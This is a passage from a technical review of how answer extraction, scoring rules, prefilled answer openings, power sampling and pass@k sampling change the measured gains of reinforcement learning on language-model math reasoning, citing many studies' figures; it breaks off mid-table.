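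Changing the prompt can have a similar effect. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B and one of its successors on MMLU, the format share was 88% and 86% under the two main prompts but 31% under an earlier pilot prompt. With the pilot prompt, 45% of the base model's responses had no answer that the fixed extractor could read, compared with 24% after training. Among responses with a readable answer, accuracy was almost the same before and after training, at 55.8% and 56.7%. Most of the gain under this prompt came from stating an answer more often. The format share does not include that gain, because it also appears when the fixed extractor is used.

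None of these percentages applies directly to a published gain, because Lyu generated new responses with different prompts. SimpleRL-Zoo reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 38.0% to 56.6% on MMLU after training. Lyu's fixed extractor gave 53.6% and 57.4% for the same two models. The two evaluations differ by 15.6 points on the base model but only 0.8 on the trained one. This is consistent with the published evaluation undercounting the base model's correct answers, but the prompts, questions and sampling also differed.

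The problem could affect many other papers. In Lyu's survey of 18 releases, 13 of 17 sets of multiple-choice results outside mathematics came from extracting answers from generated text. One came from comparing the probabilities the model gave to the options, which needs no extractor. The papers gave no method for the other three.

### Strict and lenient scoring

Chang and colleagues split gains in a similar way on GSM8K. Their strict scorer reads only the number after the hash signs. Their lenient scorer uses the same number if there is one and otherwise takes the last number in the response, so it never scores a response lower than the strict scorer does.

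For either model, let S be the strict score, L the lenient score and G the gap between them, L − S. Then S = L − G. Writing 0 for the model before training and 1 for the model after it,

strict gain = S1 − S0 = (L1 − G1) − (L0 − G0) = (G0 − G1) + (L1 − L0)

The first bracket on the right is how much the gap closes, and the second is the lenient gain. This is Lyu's split with the lenient scorer in place of the fixed extractor. The split is only arithmetic, so it does not prove what caused either part.

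Qwen2.5-1.5B's strict score rose from 11.1% to 75.4%, while its lenient score rose from 70.7% to 75.4%. Of the 64.3-point gain in the strict score, 59.7 points came from closing the gap between the two scores and 4.6 from the rise in the lenient score.

| Starting model and prompt | Strict before | Strict after | Strict gain | Gap closing | Lenient gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, default | 11.1 | 75.4 | 64.3 | 59.7 | 4.6 |
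| Qwen2.5-1.5B, rephrased | 54.4 | 74.5 | 20.1 | 16.1 | 3.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, one solved example | 55.5 | 72.3 | 16.8 | 13.1 | 3.6 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, default | 10.2 | 41.5 | 31.3 | 26.2 | 5.2 |
| OLMo-2-7B, default | 65.6 | 85.4 | 19.9 | 15.8 | 4.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, default | 77.7 | 91.6 | 13.9 | 14.1 | −0.2 |

(Rounding causes small mismatches.)

Rephrasing the prompt raised the smaller Qwen model's starting score to 54.4% without any training. That increase equals 67% of the gain from training under the default prompt. Across the three prompts, the gain from training barely changed under lenient grading (4.6, 3.9 and 3.6 points) but ranged from 16.8 to 64.3 points under strict grading, which is a good reason to trust the lenient measurement more.

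The table includes only instruction-tuned starting models, so it does not measure the gap for an ordinary base model. The results do show that even instruction-tuned models don't always answer in the format a scorer expects.

On easier questions, the strict score can be almost useless for measuring a model's ability. Chang and colleagues generated 500 new arithmetic problems and tested Qwen2.5-1.5B on them with greedy decoding. Training raised its strict score from 1.0% to 98.8%, but its lenient score was already 98.4% before training.

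The choice of scorer can even determine whether a trained model appears to solve problems that the starting model can't. With 256 attempts per GSM8K question and strict scoring, the trained model solved 49 questions that the starting model didn't, and the starting model solved 5 that the trained model didn't. Under lenient scoring of the same responses, those counts were 5 and 10, a difference too small to show a change in either direction.

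Lenient scoring also makes mistakes. Some responses state the correct answer and then repeat a quantity from the question, so a program that takes the last number misses the answer. Chang and colleagues therefore had people outside the study judge 625 responses by the answer each one gave. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, they estimated a real gain of 2.1 to 4.8 points, depending on how unclear responses are treated. The sample gives a 95% interval of −27 to +30 points, so it cannot confirm that the answers improved, but it does show that the strict gain overstated any improvement by at least 33.9 points.

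### Lenient gains from longer training

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* compares strict and lenient scores for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct after a short run and after much longer training. The reward required a correct answer inside tags or a box. The paper also measures the tag rate, the share of responses with a valid tag or box, whether or not the answer is correct.

| Model | Strict | Lenient | Tag rate |
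|---|---|---|---|
| Before the short run | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| After the short run | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |
| Base model, longer-training comparison | 5.0% | 30.0% | 10.8% |
| After 2,000 further steps | 40.8% | 40.8% | 98.3% |

Of the short run's 12.5-point gain in strict score, 9.2 points came from narrowing the gap between the strict and lenient scores, and 3.3 came from a rise in the lenient score. The intervals around the two lenient scores overlap heavily (20% to 36% before the run and 23% to 40% after), so the run may not have improved the answers.

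Strengthening the formatting features directly in the starting model, without reinforcement learning, raised its strict score to 19.2% and its tag rate to 60.0%, slightly above the levels after the short run.

The short run had levelled off because its schedule kept shrinking the updates. When the researchers continued training with a constant learning rate, the lenient score reached 40.8%, 10.8 points above the base model. They call this a modest but genuine gain in reasoning. This gain is better evidence of learning than anything in the short run, though the paper gives no interval for it. Format still accounted for more of the improvement. The strict score rose 35.8 points, and 25.0 of those came from the narrowing gap between the strict and lenient scores.

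The paper also reports how much of the trained model's advantage could be reproduced by giving the untrained model solved examples. On GSM8K, examples raised the untrained model from 39.6% to 74.8%, closing 97% of the gap to the trained model's 76.0% without examples. On MATH-500, they raised it from 36.0% to 45.2%, closing 36% of the gap to the trained model's 61.4%. As with the template results on AIME, better elicitation of the base model explains much less of the gain on harder problems.

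### When a trained format overrides the request

If training taught models to present answers clearly in general, a model trained to use boxes should still use another format on request. Chang and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to mark answers with either hash signs or boxes, then asking each version for both formats. The table gives strict scores on GSM8K from the first of five pairs of training runs.

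| Model | Asked for hash signs | Asked for a box |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| Trained with hash signs | 91.6% | 92.3% |
| Trained with boxes | 56.4% | 92.3% |

An evaluator who asked for hash signs would report that box training lowered accuracy by 21.3 points, while one who asked for a box would report a gain of 0.6 points. When the scorer searched the whole response for an answer, results across the five pairs depended almost not at all on whether the requested format matched the training format. The box-trained model mostly still solved the problems but put the answers in the wrong place.

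Before training, 95% of the model's responses gave a number after hash signs when asked to. Box training lowered this share by 35 to 74 percentage points in four of the five runs and raised it by 2.5 points in the fifth. Nearly all the responses without hash signs had a box instead (1,038 of 1,041 in the worst run). The same four runs also followed the request less often after training when it was worded in two other ways.

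Models trained with hash signs, however, still used boxes almost every time when asked. In a similar test of OLMo-2 with two common data formats, JSON and XML, the training format had almost no effect on whether the model followed the request. Before training, that model had already followed requests for each format more than 97% of the time.

Learning a format can also corrupt the answer. Chang and colleagues gave MATH-500 problems to a model trained on GSM8K to write its final answer after hash signs. In 67 of 500 responses, it put the correct value in a box and a wrong one after the hash signs. In one response it boxed −50 and then wrote 50 after the hash signs. In another it turned 6+9i into 69.

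The model had apparently learned to write only digits after the hash signs. Among the 180 problems whose answers cannot be written with digits alone, the number answered correctly after the hash signs fell from 87 to 13. A lenient scorer that accepted the boxed value would miss this failure, so evaluators need the strict score as well.

### Whether a readable answer is a real gain

Stating an answer where a program can find it is arguably a useful ability in itself. Software that passes a model's answer to another program can't use a correct answer if it can't find it. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a model to reason in Greek, and it left out the requested answer format in 24% of its responses. RLVR then reduced this to 2.5%, while training with random rewards made no difference. Anyone building a product on the model would value that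 improvement even if the model's reasoning had not changed.

Given this reply, one can still claim that a trained model is more reliable in a particular format. The reply also applies to part of Lyu's pilot result, in which the base model often gave no readable answer. Finishing with a clear answer is a real improvement, and a different extractor would not have found clear answers in the same responses.

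The reply does not support the claim that training on mathematics made a model better at science or general knowledge. Any human reader could understand Qwen2.5-7B when it wrote "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s", and putting the B in a box did not improve the science in the answer. A claim of better reasoning needs a gain that remains when the same fair extractor reads both models' answers.

It also does not support the claim that the model follows formatting instructions better in general. Chang and colleagues found that in four of the five box-trained runs, the model became worse at following instructions to use the other format.

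Even the claim that reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable needs a fair baseline. Reinforcement learning should get credit only for the reliability that a well-prompted base model still lacks. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-1.5B gained 64 points under strict scoring with the original prompt, but rephrasing the prompt produced about two-thirds of that gain without any training, leaving about 20 points to credit to reinforcement learning. Rewarding the format alone, without checking the answer, can also produce part of the usual gain.

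## Fixing the first words of the answer and changing the sampling rule

An evaluator can also write the first few tokens of the answer for the model, or change the rule that picks tokens from the model's probabilities, while keeping the prompt and the extractor the same. Neither method changes the weights, so the resulting scores can serve as baselines.

### The opening and the continuation

Writing the start of an answer for the model, which researchers call prefilling, helps to separate two causes of a low score. If x is the question, c the opening and y everything after it, then

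p(c, y | x) = p(c | x) × p(y | x, c)

The first factor is the probability that the model opens with c, and the second is the probability that it continues with y after that opening. A base model may continue badly after any opening, or it may continue well after openings it rarely writes. Prefilling fixes c, so the score depends only on the continuation.

*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, by Wang, Dravid and colleagues, reports a clear case of good openings that a base model is unlikely to produce. They sampled 2,000 answers to MATH-500 questions from the base model Olmo-3-7B. Most began with a full stop, which completed the last sentence of the prompt, and accuracy depended heavily on the line break that followed.

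| Start of the response | Share of responses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full stop and blank line | 29% | 71.6% |
| Full stop and single line break | 56% | 24.8% |
| Anything else | 15% | 45.6% |
| All responses | 100% | 41.5% |

The overall score is the average of the three openings' accuracies, weighted by each opening's share of responses, and more than half of the responses began with the least accurate opening. On the 340 problems where some responses began with the blank line and others didn't, accuracy was 47 percentage points higher for those that did, so easier problems don't explain the pattern. When the researchers supplied the full stop and blank line every time, accuracy rose to 76.6%.

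### Finding an opening without an answer key

An earlier decoding method by Xuezhi Wang and Denny Zhou (2024) tries alternative first tokens separately for each problem, which can uncover reasoning that greedy decoding misses. Wang, Dravid and colleagues instead look for one fixed opening, a few tokens long, that works on every problem.

The search starts with 30 MATH training problems. A beam search, which extends partial texts one token at a time and keeps only the most probable, produces 20 openings of up to two tokens. The model then writes 16 answers to each problem after each opening. The search selects the opening with the lowest average answer entropy, a measure of disagreement that is 0 bits if all 16 answers match and 1 bit if they split evenly between two values. The selection doesn't require correct answers, but a model that keeps giving the same wrong answer would also have low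 entropy.

For Olmo-3-7B, the search chose an opening consisting of a full stop, a blank line and "Okay". The researchers later tried 500 openings on MATH-500 itself, and the best scored only 1.1 points higher. An evaluator can therefore find a strong opening without using the test to choose it, and so avoid inflating the baseline.

### How much of the gain a cue recovers

The recovery rate, used earlier for templates, also puts these results on a common scale. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, write it as

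recovery rate = [pass@1(base model with the change) − pass@1(base model)] ÷ [pass@1(RL model) − pass@1(base model)]

Applied to the scores that Wang and colleagues report, it gives the last column below. The cue for Qwen3-14B is "Alright" and a comma.

| Base model and benchmark | No cue | With cue | After RL | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B, MATH-500 | 42.2 | 77.9 | 75.0 | 109% |
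| Olmo-3-7B, AMC 2023 | 30.9 | 59.5 | 66.2 | 81% |
| Olmo-3-7B, AIME 2024 | 12.0 | 23.3 | 35.2 | 49% |
| Olmo-3-7B, AIME 2025 | 11.8 | 22.7 | 30.0 | 60% |
| Qwen3-14B, MATH-500 | 72.2 | 86.6 | 86.8 | 99% |
| Qwen3-14B, AIME 2024 | 10.1 | 30.0 | 26.6 | 121% |
| Qwen3-14B, AIME 2025 | 7.6 | 21.3 | 21.9 | 96% |

Fixing the first two tokens of the answer matches reinforcement learning on MATH-500 for both models. On AIME, it recovers about half of Olmo's gain from RL and all or nearly all of Qwen's. The Qwen results may overstate the effect of the fixed tokens, because Qwen's RL model trained for only 300 steps on MATH problems, which are easier than AIME problems. The Olmo comparison uses the RL model that Olmo's developers released.

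Cues don't help every model. Llama-3.1-8B scored no more than 2% with any opening tested under the same zero-shot prompt, and when the prompt included four solved examples, the cues lowered its score. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which already writes full solutions, gained only 2 to 3 points from the better cues. A cue chosen on mathematics can also lower scores on other tasks. For example, "Alright" lowered Qwen3-14B's score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from 86.3% to 82.6%.

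Solved examples don't replace a cue either. With four of them in the prompt, Olmo-3-7B scored 38.8% on MATH-500 without a cue and 67.5% with one.

The trained model may also need a cue. Wang and colleagues tested Olmo-3-32B on MATH-500 before and after reinforcement learning, using both the prompt from training and one that asked for a boxed answer.

| Prompt | Base | Base with cue | RL | RL with cue |
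|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt used in training | 69.8 | 85.2 | 89.7 | 89.8 |
| Boxed answer | 46.0 | 91.5 | 54.3 | 92.4 |

Without cues, the gain from reinforcement learning is 19.9 points under the training prompt and 8.3 points under the boxed prompt. With the boxed prompt and a cue for both models, the gain is 0.9 points. An evaluator who looked for a cue only for the base model would conclude that reinforcement learning had lowered accuracy from 91.5% to 89.7%.

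### Whether the cue just buys longer answers

The cue lengthened Olmo-3-7B's average response from about 4,800 to 6,700 tokens, so part of its effect could come from extra computation. But with some other openings, responses were about twice as long as with the cue, and the model scored lower than it did with no cue. Ten openings containing random tokens also produced longer responses, with scores from 27% to 47%.

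Wang and colleagues also cut the finished responses short and graded only what came before the cut. The responses with the cue were more accurate from 1,000 tokens onward and reached the RL model's accuracy with about half as many tokens, so length alone can't explain the gain.

### What reinforcement learning does to the opening

If the base model can produce good openings but rarely does, reinforcement learning could raise the score by making them common. In runs on MATH problems, Wang and colleagues found that training increased the probability of Olmo-3-7B's cue from 0.14 to 0.65 and that of Qwen3-14B's from 0.04 to 0.58. The base and trained versions of each model differed most in their next-token probabilities at the first two positions, and largely agreed after that when given the same preceding text.

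A swap experiment with Olmo-3-7B tested whether the opening causes the gain. One version of the model wrote the response up to the first blank line, plus two more tokens, and the other version finished it.

| Opening written by | Rest written by | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Base model | 41.7% |
| Base model | RL model | 43.7% |
| RL model | RL model | 75.1% |
| RL model | Base model | 77.7% |

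The bottom row is strong evidence that, in this run, the base model could already continue an answer as well as the RL model. The second row is harder to interpret because the base model often starts with a short "Answer:" line, so some of its openings may already contain a wrong final answer that the RL model had little chance to correct.

Wang and colleagues also edited a single weight matrix in the last layer until the base model produced the cue 95% of the time on ten training prompts. Accuracy rose nearly as high as with prefilling, again without reinforcement learning.

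### Turning "chicken" into a reasoning cue

"Okay" has no mathematical content, but it opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces in Olmo's mid-training data. Wang and colleagues tested whether the word's effect comes from this association by replacing "okay" with "chicken" throughout a mid-training set of 10 billion tokens and retraining the model from the same checkpoint.

The retrained model scored 37.2% on MATH-500 when "Chicken" was supplied after the blank line, close to its 38.3% with "Okay". A model trained on the unedited text scored 2.4% with "Chicken", and on one algebra problem it invented a question about chicken nuggets instead of answering. "Okay" still worked after the edit, perhaps because it had already helped before mid-training.

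A second edit removed that effect too. The researchers changed the label "Question:" to "Okay," in short question-and-answer documents, and accuracy with the "Okay" cue fell to 0.2%. The model now tended to write a new question after "Okay".

The same approach worked on an instruction in the prompt. After the researchers replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in the training text, the MATH-500 score with "Think duck duck goose" rose from 6% to 17%, and the score with "Think step by step" rose from 12% to 15%.

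These results explain why a cue that helps one model may do nothing for another. The best opening depends on what text followed it in the model's training data, which developers seldom publish, so an evaluator has to search again for each model and prompt.

### What remains after the opening

Zhang and colleagues found that the opening had a much smaller effect on harder problems. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and tested it on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with 16 samples per problem and a limit of 8,192 tokens. Training raised accuracy from 10.00% to 19.32%.

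The trained model usually began with "Alright, I have this problem". Prefilling "Alright" in the base model gave 13.23%, and prefilling "Alright, I" gave 11.61%, which are recovery rates of 35% and 17%. Repeated runs of the unmodified base model ranged from about 8.2% to 10.26%, so the 35% is a rough estimate.

To find where the rest of the gain came from, the researchers built a decoder called RL-Replace. At each step, it compares the base and RL models' most likely next tokens, given the same partial answer. It uses the RL model's token if the two differ and otherwise samples from the base model. Only about 4% of tokens came from the RL model, but accuracy rose to 18.44%, a recovery rate of 90.5% (95% interval 77.0% to 108.6%).

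The 90.5% shows where the gain lies, but it can't serve as a baseline. A baseline has to show what the base model can do without reinforcement learning, and RL-Replace runs the trained model at every token. The 4% also amounts to about 250 tokens per response, at the points where the two models' outputs would diverge, and each token taken from the RL model affects everything the base model writes afterwards. The average response grew from 3,248 tokens to 6,217, close to the RL model's 6,504.

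One AIME problem shows how much a single token can matter. It asks for the number of integer pairs that satisfy an equation, and the solutions form two families. In a response written with RL-Replace, the count was 51 pairs in one family and 67 in the other, for a total of 118. The base model's next token would have opened a new section, but the RL model's token, "Wait", replaced it. The base model then wrote most of the tokens in a check for overlap, which found one pair counted twice and led to the correct answer, 117. On its own, the base model never gave that answer in 16 attempts.

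The later replacements added 5.2 points (95% interval 3.1 to 7.6) over prefilling "Alright" alone, more than half of the total RL gain. Using the base model's most likely token at the points of disagreement reached only 14.74%, so most of the benefit came from the RL model's particular choices rather than from avoiding random draws.

Simple rules did not reproduce those choices. Accuracy fell to 4.48% under a rule that forced "Wait" whenever the base model started a new section after a formula. The base model's uncertainty predicted quite accurately where the two models' probabilities would differ most, but not which token to write there. A method that found the right tokens from the base model alone would provide a legitimate and much higher baseline.

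### Why the two cue results differ

A fixed opening recovers all of Qwen3-14B's gain in one study and about a third of Qwen3-4B's in the other. The studies differ in several ways that could explain this.

Zhang and colleagues' study uses harder problems, and recovery in the Olmo results is also lower on AIME than on MATH-500. But difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because the Qwen3-14B cue recovers nearly everything on AIME too.

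"Alright", which Zhang and colleagues copied from their RL model, may be a poor cue. Wang and colleagues' search on Qwen3-4B-Base found "To determine", which recovered 81% of the MATH-500 gain from their own training run. But Wang's team used plain-text prompts while Zhang's used a chat template, so the best opening could differ between the two.

That template probably also lowered the starting score. In about 43% of RL-Replace responses, "Alright" replaced the token "Assistant", which suggests that the base model was continuing the chat format instead of answering. Some of the 35% may therefore come from repairing a template mismatch like the one Liu and colleagues found in Qwen2.5-Math.

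The length limits also differed widely, at 8,192 and 31,744 tokens. A cue that leads to longer reasoning can help less under the lower limit, particularly on AIME.

The difference in training runs may matter most. Wang and colleagues trained their Qwen models for 300 steps on MATH, while Zhang and colleagues selected a checkpoint after 460 steps on DAPO-Math-17k. Both teams trained Qwen3-4B-Base, so their results can be roughly compared. Averaged over AIME 2024 and 2025, the model trained on MATH scored 13.0% and the one trained on DAPO-Math-17k scored 23.0%. A cue that adds three points would account for a third of a nine-point gain, but it could account for all of a much smaller one. On this reading, a short or easy run mostly teaches the model how to begin its answer, and a stronger run also teaches it the later choices.

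Researchers could separate these explanations by taking one base model and both RL checkpoints, searching for the best cue under each prompt, and testing every combination on MATH-500 and AIME at both length limits. If the same cue recovered most of the MATH-trained model's gain and a third of the other's, the training run would be the main cause. If recovery rose sharply with the higher limit, much of the apparent shortfall would come from truncated answers. Until someone runs this experiment, it isn't safe to apply either the 35% or the 100% figure to another model.

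### Sampling from a sharpened distribution

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, try to match reinforcement learning without supplying any words of the answer. They aim to sample from the power distribution, where each complete answer has a probability proportional to p(answer)^α. Here p is the base model's probability and α is greater than 1. With α = 4, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

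Low-temperature sampling, by contrast, sharpens one token at a time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one possible answer begins with A and has probability 0.40, while three begin with B and have probability 0.20 each. With α = 2, low-temperature sampling weights A by 0.40² and B by 0.60², so it chooses A 31% of the time. The power distribution weights A by 0.40² and B by 3 × 0.20², so it chooses A 57% of the time. It therefore favours a first token that leads to one very likely answer over one that leads to several less likely answers.

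Exact sampling would require a sum over every possible answer, so Karan and Du use an approximate method called Metropolis–Hastings. The model writes a block of 192 tokens. The sampler picks a random position anywhere in the text so far, has the model rewrite everything from there, and accepts the new version x′ in place of the old version x with probability

min{1, [p(x′)^α × q(x | x′)] ÷ [p(x)^α × q(x′ | x)]}

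where q(x′ | x) is the chance of proposing x′ when the current text is x. After ten such steps, the model adds the next block, up to 3,072 tokens in total. No answer key or trained model is involved, but the process generates about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

| MATH-500 accuracy | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 49.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 62.8 |
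| Power sampling | 74.8 | 70.6 |
| After GRPO | 78.5 | 74.0 |

Power sampling recovers 87% and 86% of the two gains, while low-temperature sampling alone recovers 67% and 54%. Power sampling therefore scores 5.8 and 7.8 points higher than low-temperature sampling, which is simpler and uses much less compute.

Karan and Du also report that power sampling beats GRPO on HumanEval, by 3.6 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 6.1 for Qwen2.5-7B. The GRPO models had trained only on mathematics, so HumanEval is outside their training domain. The largest lead, 59.8 points for the instruction-tuned Phi-3.5-mini, is weak evidence that power sampling can match a successful training run, because GRPO had lowered that model's score from 21.3% to 13.4%.

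Zhang and colleagues compared the same sampler with sampling from the base model at a temperature of 0.6. On MATH-500, the sampler added 2.4 to 3.5 points across three models and recovered 18% to 27% of the RL gain. Much of the difference from the original 86% to 87% comes from this stronger baseline.

On AIME, power sampling gave no consistent benefit. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 9.58% on the 2024 problems, compared with 10.00% under standard sampling. On the 2025 problems it scored 13.75%, but greedy decoding reached 13.33% with a fraction of the compute. Qwen3-8B-Base did worse with power sampling than with standard sampling or greedy decoding in both years. The share of AIME responses with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share ending in repetition nearly doubled. This may be because repetitive text is easy to predict, so power sampling favors it along with other high-probability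 text.

These results come from one configuration, with the sharpening strength α set to 4 for every question. *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that the best strength varies between questions, and that adjusting it works better than using a fixed value. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) reduces the running time to about 2.5 to 3.5 times that of standard decoding.

The sampler also probably does not reach its target, the power distribution. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, found that at practical budgets it mostly keeps whichever rewrite is more probable under the base model. A simpler search, which generates several answers in parallel and periodically keeps the most probable ones, reproduced most of the gains of a related power sampler. When they trained models to match the power distribution much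 more closely, accuracy improved over low-temperature sampling only for some models and tasks.

The scores are still valid baselines despite this, because the base model reached 74.8% whatever the sampler is doing. But it weakens the argument that reinforcement learning works by approximating the power distribution. It also gives evaluators a less compute-intensive method to try first: generate several answers and keep the one with the highest probability under the base model.

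## Number of attempts, temperature and length limits

Prompts, openings and samplers are all ways to improve a single answer. An evaluator can instead let the base model answer each question many times and count it as solved if any answer is correct. Yue and colleagues rely on this test to argue that RLVR adds no new abilities.

### The pass@k estimator

The simplest way to measure pass@k is to draw k answers and see whether one is correct, but the result is noisy. Yue and colleagues use an estimator from earlier work on code generation. The evaluator samples n answers to a question, where n is at least k, counts the c correct ones and calculates

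pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of k-answer subsets that contain only wrong answers. The result is therefore the chance that a randomly chosen subset of k answers contains a success, as *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) puts it.

Suppose a model answers a question 10 times and gets it right twice. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten answers, and 56 of them include only wrong ones, so the estimate of pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. This method is unbiased. Putting the observed success rate of 20% into 1 − (1 − p)³ instead gives 49%, and estimates made this way are too low on average. The benchmark score is the average pass@3 estimate over all questions.

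Giving the base model many attempts at each question and counting one success as enough sets a generous baseline. A base model that rambles, ignores the requested format or rarely picks a good opening can still get credit for its best attempt. If a trained model solves questions that its base fails in all of a thousand attempts, poor elicitation becomes a less convincing explanation for the difference.

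Counting a question as solved if any of several attempts is correct is generous because the evaluator uses the answer key to pick out the correct attempt. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) report the size of this effect in *Reachability Is Not Realization*. On 150 GSM8K questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 13.3% with its default procedure and 18.7% with a majority vote over eight samples. Counting a question as solved if any of the eight was correct gave 44.7%, a score no user could have obtained without the answers.

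### Where the curves cross

Yue and colleagues compared five base models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and three sizes of Qwen2.5) with RL-trained versions on six mathematics benchmarks. They drew 128 answers per question in most tests and 1,024 on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. Under the shared zero-shot prompt, the base models often produced unformatted or nonsensical text, but they still gave correct answers when sampled enough times.

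The trained models led at k = 1, but the base models improved faster as k grew and overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva Math, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B started almost 30 points above their base models on AIME 2024, but the base models eventually overtook them too. Of the 30 AIME 2024 problems, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 at least once, while its RL-trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. Tests on code and on mathematics with images showed the same pattern.

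The paper's own controlled training runs gave less one-sided results. Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems from Omni-MATH and tested it on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH-500.

| Training | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH-500 pass@1 | MATH-500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| Reinforce++ | 28.0 | 69.7 | 75.4 | 96.8 |
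| GRPO, 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| GRPO, 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| GRPO, 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

In the main comparison of six RL algorithms, every trained model beat the base model on MATH-500 at k = 256, but only by one to six questions. On Omni-MATH, three did slightly better than the base model and three did worse. Both results are close to ties. Longer training had a clearer effect: it lowered the Omni-MATH score by 5.2 points, or about 43 questions. The evidence for a narrowing effect is therefore stronger for long runs than for reinforcement learning in general.

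Small differences between curves at the largest k are also unreliable. Yue and colleagues set n, the number of attempts per question, equal to the largest k, so each question's score there depends only on whether at least one attempt succeeded. If a model solves a question once in 256 attempts on average, a given set of 256 attempts has only a 63% chance of including a success. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Pass@k*, warn that pass@k often gives unstable rankings when samples are limited. They recommend estimating each model's success rate with an interval around it.

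A larger disagreement comes from Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B on 92,000 examples from six fields, including mathematics, code and logic, and called the results Guru-7B and Guru-32B. On AIME 2024, the curves for Guru-7B and its base model crossed at k = 64, as Yue and colleagues would predict, but Guru-32B stayed ahead of its base model at every k tested.

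Model size can't be the whole reason, because Yue and colleagues saw DAPO-32B fall behind the same base model on the same benchmark. The training data and decoding settings also differed. Cheng, Hao and colleagues' standard evaluation used a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.7, which restricts each draw to the most likely tokens that together hold 70% of the probability. Yue and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. Raising either setting improved pass@k at large k in the Guru tests, so the point where two pass@k curves meet depends partly on the decoding settings.

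At large k, Guru-7B and Guru-32B also solved more Zebra Puzzles, which are logic problems with many interlocking clues, than their base models. This may be a new skill, since such puzzles are probably rare in pretraining data. Answer format could also explain some of the gain. Three other RL-trained 7B models, which had not trained on these puzzles, averaged 1% or less under a scoring rule that gives partial credit. Even a badly filled-in grid should earn more than that, so the scorer probably failed to parse many of their answers, and it may have failed to parse some of the base models' answers too.

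Results outside mathematics vary. On factual questions, *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that RL-trained models had a substantial lead up to k = 64, but that it narrowed towards k = 256. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) found that, on one group of tasks, a tool-using agent's lead over its base model widened as k grew.

### Realized and reachable answers

Average curves don't show which questions a model started or stopped solving after training, so Li and colleagues followed individual questions before and after it. They call a question realized if the model's default procedure answers it correctly, and reachable if at least one of a fixed number of samples is correct. Reachability depends on the sampling budget, temperature, answer format and grading rule, so a model may be able to solve a question that it never solves in the test.

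They tested 300 questions from DART, a collection of mathematics problems, with 200 samples per question at a temperature of 0.8.

| Model pair | Realized before | Realized after | Reachable before | Reachable after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B and DAPO-32B | 55.0% | 69.7% | 96.0% | 82.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B and SimpleRL | 68.3% | 80.3% | 94.0% | 93.3% |

DAPO-32B gained 14.7 points in realized questions and lost 13.3 points in reachable ones. Li and colleagues also tested both pairs on GSM8K. Across the four comparisons, training produced between 11 and 68 newly realized questions, all of which the base model had already reached. Training mostly helped with questions that the base model already solved often. When the base model's default answer was wrong but more than 35% of its samples were correct, the trained model's default answer was right 85% to 92% of the time.

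That is good evidence about where these gains came from, but a weak test of whether reinforcement learning lets a model reach questions that its base model can't. Qwen2.5-32B had already reached 288 of the 300 DART questions, so DAPO-32B could reach at most 12 new ones, which were presumably very hard. A benchmark on which the base model reaches half the questions would be more informative.

The drop in DAPO-32B's reach is harder to dismiss. When Li and colleagues doubled the samples to 400 on half of the questions, the trained model stayed at 85.3%, while the base model rose from 95.3% to 96.0%. One possible cause is the training data. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that DAPO's training problems all had integer answers. A model that had learned to give only integers would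 keep missing questions whose answer is a fraction or a formula, however many attempts it had. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation, but breaking down the results by answer type would do so.

The paper also reports a similar drop in another model family. With 64 samples on 150 DART questions, mathematics-only RLVR raised an OLMo base model's realized score from 12.7% to 25.3% but lowered its reach from 74.0% to 60.7%. Supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces, which trains a model to imitate written solutions, raised the reach to 82.0%. Prompt format also accounts for some of the realized gains, according to a separate control in the paper.

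*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* examines 29 GSM8K problems that RL training seems to have fixed. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got them wrong with greedy decoding, and its RL-trained version got them right. The researchers then sampled the base model 64 times on each problem.

| k | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
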